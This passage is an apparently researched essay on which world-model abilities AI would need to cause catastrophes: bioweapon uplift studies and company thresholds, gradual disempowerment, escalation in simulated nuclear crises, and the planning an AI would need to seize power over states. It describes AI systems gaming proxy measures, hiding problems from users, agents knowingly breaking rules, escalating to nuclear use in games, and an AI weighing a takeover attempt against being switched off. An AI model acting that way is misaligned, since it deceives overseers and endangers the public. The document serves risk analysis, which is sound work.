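An AI system acting alone would also need people or machines to do the physical work. It would have to predict how suppliers and technicians would respond to its requests. Some companies that sell genetic material, for example, screen orders for dangerous sequences. A human who already has a laboratory needs less help with these tasks.

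### A laboratory trial with novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). The questions did not test whether a novice could use such answers in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. The virus was harmless. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques,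 but they could try each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that people with models would succeed at a typical task 1.42 times as often, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by about a quarter, or they might have more than doubled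 it.

Participants with models did get further through the work. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But the models frequently gave wrong answers in one task, and novices may not know enough to recognise them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests they needed to see someone do the work.

Language models help novices far more on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of such tasks, and those with models were about four times as accurate. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that the models were better at supplying written knowledge than practical skill.

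The laboratory trial was easier than real weapons work in some ways, because participants received a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process. But they used mid-2025 models, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the result is weak evidence of what novices could do with current ones.

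Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the trial, argues that help for experts matters more and will become dangerous first. Experts already have the practical skill that the novices lacked, and can spot more of a model's mistakes. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it doesn't address this concern.

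### Known and novel weapons

AI companies judge these dangers mainly from written tests and exercises with experts. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon of either kind.

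These thresholds require different things of a world model. For a known weapon, a model can rely heavily on what other people learned from past experiments. Nobody knows in advance whether a novel weapon design will work, so the model has to predict the result, or someone has to find it out through slow experiments.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1, though the company acknowledges that it is hard to be sure. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of CB-2 because it has few new ideas and poor strategic judgement, and tends to make mistakes that only experts catch. In exercises, it presented optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until challenged, and users who did not know what to challenge carried its errors forward.

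In June 2025, OpenAI expected the successors of o3 to reach the level it calls "High" in biology, and it worried about novices copying existing weapons rather than AI inventing new ones, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons* (2025). TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports that by 2026 OpenAI had given this rating even to GPT-5.5 Instant, a model designed for speed.

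Anthropic's June decision about the earlier Claude Mythos 5 was much closer. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a novel weapon. The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise in which teams designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the work, which the teams did in 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

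With Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so the reversal may mean little. Both exercises produced plans on paper, and Anthropic notes that it could not physically test the biological designs from its June evaluations.

Other June results suggest that making a weapon is harder for the models than planning how to use it. Five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. They reported that it helped least with obtaining and producing the weapon, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also found that the model did not account for how errors compound over a long programme with many steps. In a laboratory, correcting each error can take days.

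There are reasons to treat the CB-2 judgements with caution. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic changed the wording of the threshold from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to being able to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, and Mythos 5 might have come closer to meeting the old one. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but objects that the decision may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check.

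### When a maker has to foresee the response

One could object that anyone who makes a disease and cares about the outcome needs a model of society, because people respond as a disease spreads. Health authorities trace and isolate cases, companies develop vaccines, and frightened people stay at home.

The response can determine how large an outbreak becomes. Each generation of cases is smaller than the last once people prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections, where R is the average number of people each case would otherwise infect. That is a third of infections if R is 1.5 and two thirds if R is 3. Timing matters even more. If an outbreak starts with one case, R is 3, and measures cut it to 0.75 after the fifth generation, about 1,100 people are infected in total. If the same measures start after the tenth generation, about 266,000 are. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues,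 2026), a report on exercises held by the American research institute RAND, lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities that the US government could develop.

However, the response can fail even if the maker did not foresee it. If the authorities notice the disease five generations late, a maker who knew nothing about them causes as much harm as one who had predicted the delay. A maker with a good model of public health would be more likely to cause a large outbreak, but a disease could exceed California's threshold even if its maker had no such model.

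The objection is much stronger when the maker needs a particular result. A state that wanted to harm a rival's population but spare its own would have to predict travel, border closures and vaccination in both countries. Someone using a disease for blackmail would have to predict whether a government would give in. Nobody can call a disease back after releasing it, so these predictions would have to be right the first time.

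Causing human extinction would require still more knowledge of society. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, written by a RAND scientist, argues that it would not be easy, because a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Many of the survivors would probably be on islands or in remote settlements, or would have isolated themselves. Anyone who wanted to kill them too would have to know where they were and predict how they would protect themselves.

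## Which catastrophes come from missing or mistaken models of the world?

Someone who releases a disease or a computer virus can do great harm without a model of society, and a better model would usually help them do more harm. Gradual loss of control and military escalation are different because most of the people involved do not want the outcome. It may happen partly because nobody foresaw where their decisions were leading, so an accurate global world model could help them avoid it.

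### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. He argues that trial and error works well when people can quickly measure the results. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages on him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether his choice will lead to the society he wants.

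Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies for any goal that gives quick results. Companies and governments will therefore rely on measurable substitutes for what they want, such as reported crime in place of crime. When a powerful system optimizes hard for a substitute, the substitute stops reflecting what they want.

Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and the victims report 800 of them. An AI system that runs the police could prevent 100 burglaries, cutting reports to 720. It could also make reporting so tedious that only 60 per cent of victims bother, cutting reports to 600 without preventing any burglaries. A system trained to reduce reports would choose the second option, and the city's statistics would show burglary falling by a quarter.

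Christiano expects people to catch such problems for a while. The city could survey residents about burglaries and train the system on their answers. But each fix creates a new number to exploit, and eventually the fixes become too complicated for people to design. People then use trial and error to find fixes as well, with another measurable target. In the end, the systems work against any large reform because it would lower the numbers they pursue.

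He doubts there would be a clear moment of failure. People really would be getting richer for a time, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether things were going badly. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

The AI systems in this story could be well informed. A 2020 summary of the debate about the essay has a section headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. The police system might know exactly how many burglaries go unreported and still make reporting harder, just as the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were breaking the rules. The mayor is the one with a mistaken world model, because she thinks burglary has fallen. Giving the police system more knowledge would help her only if the system had a reason to share it.

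The second half of Christiano's essay describes systems that understand the world in detail and seek influence for themselves, which is closer to a takeover scenario.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) focus less on bad measurements than on what keeps institutions serving human interests. Economies, states and cultures do so partly because they depend on human work and thought. For example, a government that drives its people to strike or emigrate loses tax revenue and soldiers.

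AI could remove this dependence by doing the same work more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which would have little incentive to represent its citizens. It could also use AI to influence what people believe, making it harder for them to organise against it. Tom Davidson makes a similar point about culture in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), his notes on the paper. Cultures have so far evolved within limits that kept people productive, and therefore alive, and those limits would disappear if nobody needed human labour.

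States that live on oil are a partial test of the argument. Many give their citizens little say in government, but Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, so established institutions can survive a change in how the state earns its money. However, Norway still needed its people as workers and soldiers, and the argument is about a state that no longer needs them.

Competition could drive the change even if nobody wanted it. Suppose an AI system makes fewer bad loans than a bank's 100 loan officers, and the bank replaces a fifth of the remaining officers with it each year. Every cut saves money and improves the results the bank measures. After ten years only 11 officers remain, and they may be badly out of practice at overruling the system. A rival bank that kept all its officers would have higher costs and might go out of business.

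The lending system needs only a local world model of borrowers and repayments. The bank has no reason to model what happens when courts, newspapers and ministries make the same choice. Changes in one area also affect the others. For example, richer AI companies can influence politics, which sets the rules under which they grow.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence would be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

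*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption matters because the argument works only if AI replaces nearly all human work. A state that still needed a third of its people to work would have to worry about a strike.

### Would people notice and change course?

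People have corrected slow, worldwide harms before. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. In that case scientists could measure the damage, and manufacturers could develop substitutes at moderate cost.

Loss of human influence is harder to measure. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on AI use do not distinguish uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. Programmers who let AI write all their code might be losing control of their work or getting far more done. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that human control in armed forces could decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority.

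*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs in real chatbot conversations that individual users had adopted distorted beliefs. Among conversations where users gave feedback, these signs became markedly more common from June 2025. Signs that users had gone on to act in distorted ways were rarer and rose more slowly. People who give feedback may differ from other users, and the trend could partly reflect changes in who gives it. The trend is also weak evidence about whether institutions are losing touch with people.

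Even people who notice the problem may be unable to act alone. The bank could know it was losing the ability to overrule its system and still have to match its competitors. A better world model would help only if it enabled the banks or their regulator to find a rule that all the banks could accept.

### Would aligned systems warn them?

Critics of the gradual scenario reply that if AI systems honestly served their users, a shareholder or minister could ask whether a proposed change would reduce her own power, and reject it if so. This doesn't require much public spirit, because most powerful people want to stay powerful. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with enormous power. Everyone would lose control only if the AI systems deceived or defied their users.

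One answer is that an organisation which waits for its managers to think will lose to one whose AI decides in seconds. This is a good argument against requiring human approval for every decision, but the critics' argument only requires people to occasionally ask how the whole organisation works. A more troubling problem is that leaders often understand a danger but would lose too much by acting on it. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades, and their response is still too small to prevent serious damage.

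The warning also has to be correct, which is where global world models matter most. The lending system learns from every borrower who fails to repay. No system gets comparable feedback on handing a society's decisions to AI, because no society has done it, and the first to do so might be unable to reverse it. Companies also pay mainly for systems that do particular jobs well, so AI could become good enough to replace most workers before it could predict what replacing them would do to society.

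People can lose control through advice alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose an adviser gets every answer on one subject wrong. A user who checks half of its answers has a 97 per cent chance of catching the problem within five answers. If years of good advice have led her to check only one in fifty, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A pre-release safety test that finds no individual answer dangerous does not measure this decline in checking.

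The critics' objection is still strong against the claim that humanity would lose all control while its AI systems remained honest, because some powerful people could prevent that by asking the right question and acting on the answer. But the objection assumes those systems have a good global model, so it supports the idea that such a model protects people.

### Misjudging an opponent

In 1982 Argentina's military government occupied the Falkland Islands, expecting that Britain would not fight for them. Britain sent a fleet, and more than 900 people died in the war. An AI system advising leaders in such a crisis could prevent this kind of mistake or make it itself.

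The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 how misjudgement can cause a war that neither side would choose with full information. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each, war would cost each 10, and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth 50 to A (60 − 10) and 30 to B (40 − 10), so any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

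Now suppose that A's adviser puts the chance of victory at 85 per cent. A then expects 75 from a war and will not accept less, but B will not offer more than 70. In general, the two countries cannot agree if A's estimate of its chance of victory exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the two countries' combined costs, which here are 20 points.

If both countries believed the same wrong figure of 85 per cent, A would want at least 75 and B would give up as much as 95, so they could still agree. Shared errors can make a market crash worse, but in this example only disagreement causes war. An adviser that told each side it was likely to win would be much more dangerous than one that gave both sides the same wrong answer.

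The damage to each side from a nuclear war would far outweigh the value of almost any territory, so in this calculation a disagreement about the odds of winning is not enough to cause one. More plausibly, one side makes a threat, expecting the other to give in, and the other does not. Whether this happens depends on how well each side predicts the other's next move.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

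*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both studies used much older models and most such experiments involved single decisions or very simple games.

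In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times in different crises, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, and twelve had a deadline.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 described actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these on a scale hidden from the models, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Occasionally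 the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the threat of strategic attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen slightly less extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 actions.

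The table leaves out the games between copies when counting wins. The forecast errors are in points on Payne's scale.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Average forecast error in open-ended games | Average error when it expected too little escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | 172 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | 179 |

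The models usually forecast well, but they made some of their worst errors near a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which scores 850, and won the game. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but it still forecast only another threat.

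Claude and Gemini had learned from many turns of feedback that GPT-5.2 held back, but the approaching deadline changed its behavior, and they had no turns left to learn from their mistake. A human leader who relied on either model's forecast would have been badly misled at the most important moment.

### When accurate forecasts make war more likely

Payne's games also provide evidence against the idea that an accurate model of an opponent prevents escalation. In the open-ended games, Claude correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would not retaliate strongly, and it used that prediction to escalate and win. When Claude played itself, each side had good reason to believe the other's threats, but the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Payne concludes that credible threats on both sides can speed up a conflict.

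The second case is weaker evidence than it looks because it was a single game in which one side was told that the opportunity might not come again. The long, restrained game between two copies of GPT-5.2 used a different scenario, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the scenario. Fearon's calculation also assumes that each side will accept any agreement that is better for it than war. Models that never concede anything can't reach such an agreement, however well they predict each other.

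An accurate forecast can even give a country a reason to fight. Suppose B correctly predicts that A's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent within ten years. At that point, A could demand at least 80 of the disputed territory's 100 points. If B cannot trust A to keep an agreement made today, B may prefer to fight while its chances are better. Fearon treated this as a separate cause of war, and better information does not remove it. In all of Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned about acting before the balance shifted.

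These simulations cannot show how likely AI advice is to cause a war. The states were fictional, the prompts gave leaders traits such as a high tolerance for risk, and the games had winners. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate their effect. No humans played the games for comparison. The models also played the leaders, though Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Human leaders could reject a model's advice and would have their own reasons to fear a nuclear war.

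The simulations are better evidence that a model can forecast an opponent well for many turns and then fail when the situation changes. If leaders want to avoid a war, correcting such errors would make one less likely, because they could see which threats their opponent would resist and which agreements it would accept. But better forecasts could make war more likely if leaders want to win at almost any cost.

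Better global models would reduce the danger of gradual loss of control more reliably than the danger of war, provided that people could get honest predictions and act on them together. Few people would choose to lose control if they saw it coming, whereas some leaders do choose war. But a system that could predict how ministers, voters and generals would react to a warning could also use those predictions to manipulate them.

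## What would an AI need to know to seize power over states?

To gain lasting control of a country, an AI system would have to do more than manipulate a few ministers. It would also have to deal with police forces, armies, courts and the engineers who can switch off its computers, most of whom would not want it to succeed. This seems to require a very broad world model. Researchers disagree about how accurate the model would have to be and whether any system could make it accurate enough.

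### Why Carlsmith requires strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a six-premise argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion (advanced capability). These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world (agentic planning). That model can "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot" of gaining and keeping power over humans (strategic awareness).

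AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has the second property but not the third, strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack strategic awareness too. His rough test is whether a system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use those predictions when it plans. A chatbot that could write a good essay about coups would not qualify if that knowledge had no effect on its plans.

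Carlsmith requires strategic awareness mainly to explain why an AI would want power. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a planner that understands this has a reason to seek them. AlphaGo could play more games if nobody ever unplugged it, but its model doesn't include a plug or an owner, so it can't plan around them.

The requirement is therefore much weaker than the requirement for a successful takeover. Most adults could say what would happen if they resisted arrest, but very few could organise a coup.

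In a later essay, Carlsmith adds conditions that depend on the accuracy of the AI's model. The AI must care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. If it has to finish a coding task in ten minutes, stealing computers may take too long to help. Seizing power must also look better to it than its best alternative, given the chance of success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and how bad failure would be.

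Suppose an AI values carrying on as normal at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It will attempt a takeover if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If an inaccurate global model leads it to estimate 70 per cent when the real chance is 20, it will try, and will fail four times out of five. An inaccurate global model can therefore cause a takeover attempt as well as prevent a successful one. A failed attempt could still kill far more than 50 people.

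Carlsmith also gives two reasons to be careful about what a takeover requires. First, people have often claimed that an AI would need some ability for a task because humans use it, and he thinks these claims have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little broad understanding of what is going on, which one might have expected driving to require. Second, the knowledge need not be in one system. He imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several programs that are strategically aware only in combination. One predicts earnings, another generates plans, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks.

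### What a takeover plan has to predict

A deliberate takeover would need predictions about at least four things. They differ in whether the AI could learn from a mistake.

| What the AI has to predict | Could it try again after a mistake? |
|---|---|
| Its own position, including where its copies run, who monitors them and who can switch them off | It could learn much of this quietly, but an open attempt to avoid being switched off is a one-shot step |
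| How officials, police and soldiers respond to an open move | Probably not, so this is a one-shot step |
| Which allies, human or AI, keep their promises | It could test them with small requests, but revealing the plan to the wrong ally is a one-shot step |
| How to keep control afterwards | Often, because a ruler sees results every day, but a general revolt could be irreversible |

Preparations for a takeover differ in how much they allow for trial and error. Barak and Edelman suggest in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that a takeover might involve setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories. If one company fails, the AI can start another. But a political campaign gives a clear result only every few years, and a secret laboratory is useful only until someone finds it.

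The attempted coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991 shows how hard the one-shot steps are. Its leaders included the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the interior minister, who knew the Soviet state about as well as anyone. They confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow as planned, but they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who called on people to resist. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, officers of an elite unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

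The plotters' model was broad and mostly accurate, but it was wrong about a few people at the critical moment. They could hardly have practised beforehand. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues shows that agents competent at long goals must have learned an accurate model, but it is of little help here because it assumes that every action is reversible.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that no AI is likely to gain a decisive advantage at this kind of planning. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals.

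They first argue that an AI trying to take over would face people with powerful AI tools of their own, unlike a chess program, which plays against an unaided human. The AI would have to be stronger than humans with those tools.

Barak and Edelman then divide tasks by how soon anyone can judge the result. An engineer can check a bridge design against known standards before construction, and a programmer can test a piece of software. But nobody can confidently judge a strategy for raising a country's income over a generation until the country has followed it. They count choosing shares for next week as short-term and maximising a company's value over ten years as long-term. A task's horizon, as they define it, also includes the complexity of the plan and the number of people involved.

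The main premise is that superior reasoning helps less at long horizons. Large social systems are roughly chaotic, meaning small differences grow until they change the outcome. A better forecaster has a big advantage over the next few days or weeks, but further ahead everyone's forecasts become little better than a simple rule of thumb, and extra intelligence adds almost nothing.

If so, most of the value of AI will come from systems with short-term goals, and people can use those systems while making the long-term decisions themselves. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can explain that selling a product at a loss will increase market share, and the human can judge whether that makes sense. An AI chief executive might propose the equivalent of a queen sacrifice in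 chess, which only an enormous tree of possible moves could justify. The board would have to trust it blindly, and Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

They conclude that an AI with long-term goals would probably have no great advantage over people assisted by short-term AI. They do not claim that such an AI is impossible, and they describe their claims as more likely true than false.

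They also argue that long-term planning is hard to train. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It finishes a 100-step task only about once in 170 attempts, so it learns very slowly. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could return to any position and try another move, but nobody can return a government to an earlier state and try again.

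This part of the argument has held up less well. Since 2022, companies have used reinforcement learning far more widely, and in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra worked towards a single goal for more than 40 hours. However, the model gets results back from a computer network throughout the task and success is easy to check, so Barak and Edelman could reasonably classify the task as short-term.

### Weather forecasts and Swedish recruits

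Barak and Edelman support their main premise with two kinds of evidence. Better technology has greatly improved weather forecasts, but their accuracy still falls steeply as the forecast period gets longer. Elaborate simulations are most useful for predictions days to weeks ahead, and beyond that, simple averages do about as well.

The comparison supports the idea that a limit exists, but it gives little evidence of where the limit lies in politics. Societies deliberately make parts of their future predictable by using laws, contracts, budgets and military chains of command to make people's behaviour more regular. Nobody can forecast the weather in Washington on 7 November 2028, but anyone can predict that the United States will hold a presidential election that day. The events that decide a takeover may be the ones where this regularity breaks down, as it did in Moscow in 1991, but an AI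 could predict much of what happens between them.

Barak and Edelman's second piece of evidence comes from cognitive tests in the Swedish army's entrance examinations. The table shows the average scores, in standard deviations above the average recruit, of men who later entered various occupations.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |
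| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 1.2 |

Politicians and chief executives make longer-term decisions than doctors or lawyers, yet on average they scored lower. Chief executives of the largest firms earned about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

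The scores are weak evidence for this because they reflect who gets these jobs, which depends on voters, boards, family connections and charm as well as on who would do the job best. The table also contains some evidence against it, since chief executives of larger firms have higher scores even though running a larger firm involves more people and probably longer plans. And the differences among these men are tiny compared with the difference between a person and an AI that can read every public document about a ministry and run thousands of copies of itself.

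AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, agrees that chaos limits prediction but makes a similar criticism. If intelligence and charisma trade off against each other, boards could choose charismatic leaders even though more intelligence would help. The paper also argues that good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can be very difficult to find, so a high level of skill may still be useful, although each additional bit of intelligence adds less. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore suggests that AI's advantage in long-term planning is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

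### How far chaos limits an AI

Pinball shows why no amount of intelligence removes the limit on prediction. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 240 million, so an initial error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position much more precisely than to within the width of an atom.

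Better measurement also brings rapidly diminishing returns. A player who measures the ball's position a thousand times more accurately can predict only about four more bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes the same point about weather and puts the useful limit of simulations at about ten days. That limit already looks a little low, because GenCast, a model Google DeepMind published in 2024, produced better probability forecasts than the leading conventional system up to 15 days ahead. Still, an improvement of a few days is consistent with each gain being harder to get than the last.

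Heninger and Johnson extend the argument to people. They find that neurons can behave chaotically, and suspect that this makes some human behaviour unpredictable even for an AI of unlimited intelligence. An AI that could not predict how a general would respond to a message would struggle to control him precisely for long. Some people who worry about AI tell a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in human extinction. AI Impacts dismisses this story, since no system could predict every link in such a chain.

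To seize power over a state, an AI would have to predict whether a regiment will obey orders, but not what each soldier thinks. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details are not, though sometimes the statistics change unpredictably too. This may happen in a political crisis, because soldiers who normally obey orders may stop within hours.

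*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies to these arguments that if chaos made ambitious plans impossible, humans could not have carried out any either. It also argues that an agent can control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. For example, a double pendulum, which has one rod swinging from the end of another, normally moves chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

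Governments control people in a similar way. Nobody can predict where everyone in a city will be at midnight, but a government that can enforce a curfew knows most will be at home. However, someone has to hold the pendulum's pivot, and a government needs police before it can impose a curfew. An AI that already had a great deal of power could replace prediction with control, so the reply better explains how an AI could keep power than how it could gain it.

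A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable system would also get around the limits on prediction by choosing plans that don't require it to predict unpredictable things. A reply to *You can't predict a game of pinball* similarly argues that skilled people mostly avoid situations where only a genius could succeed. AI Impacts agrees that a pinball-playing AI could still beat a human by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

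### Being more accurate than the opponent

In a conflict, both sides face the same unpredictable world, so an AI may need only a better model than its opponents have. Suppose two sides meet in a series of contests, and in each one both try to predict the same event. If only one side is right, it wins. Otherwise a coin toss decides. A side that is right 60 per cent of the time wins 55 per cent of the contests against an opponent that is right 50 per cent of the time. A side that is right 95 per cent of the time also wins 55 per cent against an opponent that is right 85 per cent of the time, because only the difference in accuracy matters in this example.

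A small advantage adds up if no single loss is final. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each contest has about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 independent contests. A trading firm can grow rich this way from forecasts that are wrong nearly half the time.

If people would discover the AI's plan and shut it down the first time it lost, it would have to win every contest. With a 55 per cent chance in each, it would win ten in a row about once in 400 attempts. For an even chance of winning all ten, it would have to be right about 87 percentage points more often than its opponents, which is possible only if it is almost always right and they are almost always wrong. Being more accurate than its opponents is therefore enough in a long competition, but an AI that must never lose needs something close to absolute accuracy.

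The incumbent government also benefits when both sides misjudge the situation, because in a real contest that usually leaves it in power. If the AI wins only when it is right and its opponents are wrong, it wins 30 per cent of the contests in the first example instead of 55 per cent.

Barak and Edelman could accept all this and still argue that the difference in accuracy would be small, because the AI's human opponents would have AI tools. If those tools raised human accuracy from 50 to 58 per cent, the AI's chance of winning most of the 101 contests would fall from 84 to 58 per cent. But this assumes that the tools serve their users. In the online discussion of their essay, one critic described a company that judges its software-writing AI by resource usage and by what users report in the first hour after release. Such an AI might learn to hide problems instead of fixing them, and hiding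 them takes only short-term skill. People relying on many such systems could be worse informed than if they had used none.

The argument from chaos is strongest for plans that take years, but a takeover may last only days once it is in the open, as the Soviet coup did. Carlsmith notes in his later essay that the horizon an AI needs depends on how fast it can gain and use power. An AI that acted quickly could finish while forecasts were still useful, though it would face the same one-shot steps with less time to learn between them.

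### Plans that need fewer predictions

An AI might choose a plan that works reasonably well in many possible futures. Suppose a plan tailored to the AI's forecast succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the forecast is right and 5 per cent of the time if it is wrong, while a more flexible plan succeeds half the time in either case. The tailored plan is better only if the forecast is right more than 53 per cent of the time, so a sensible planner that can't predict the future that reliably would pick the flexible plan.

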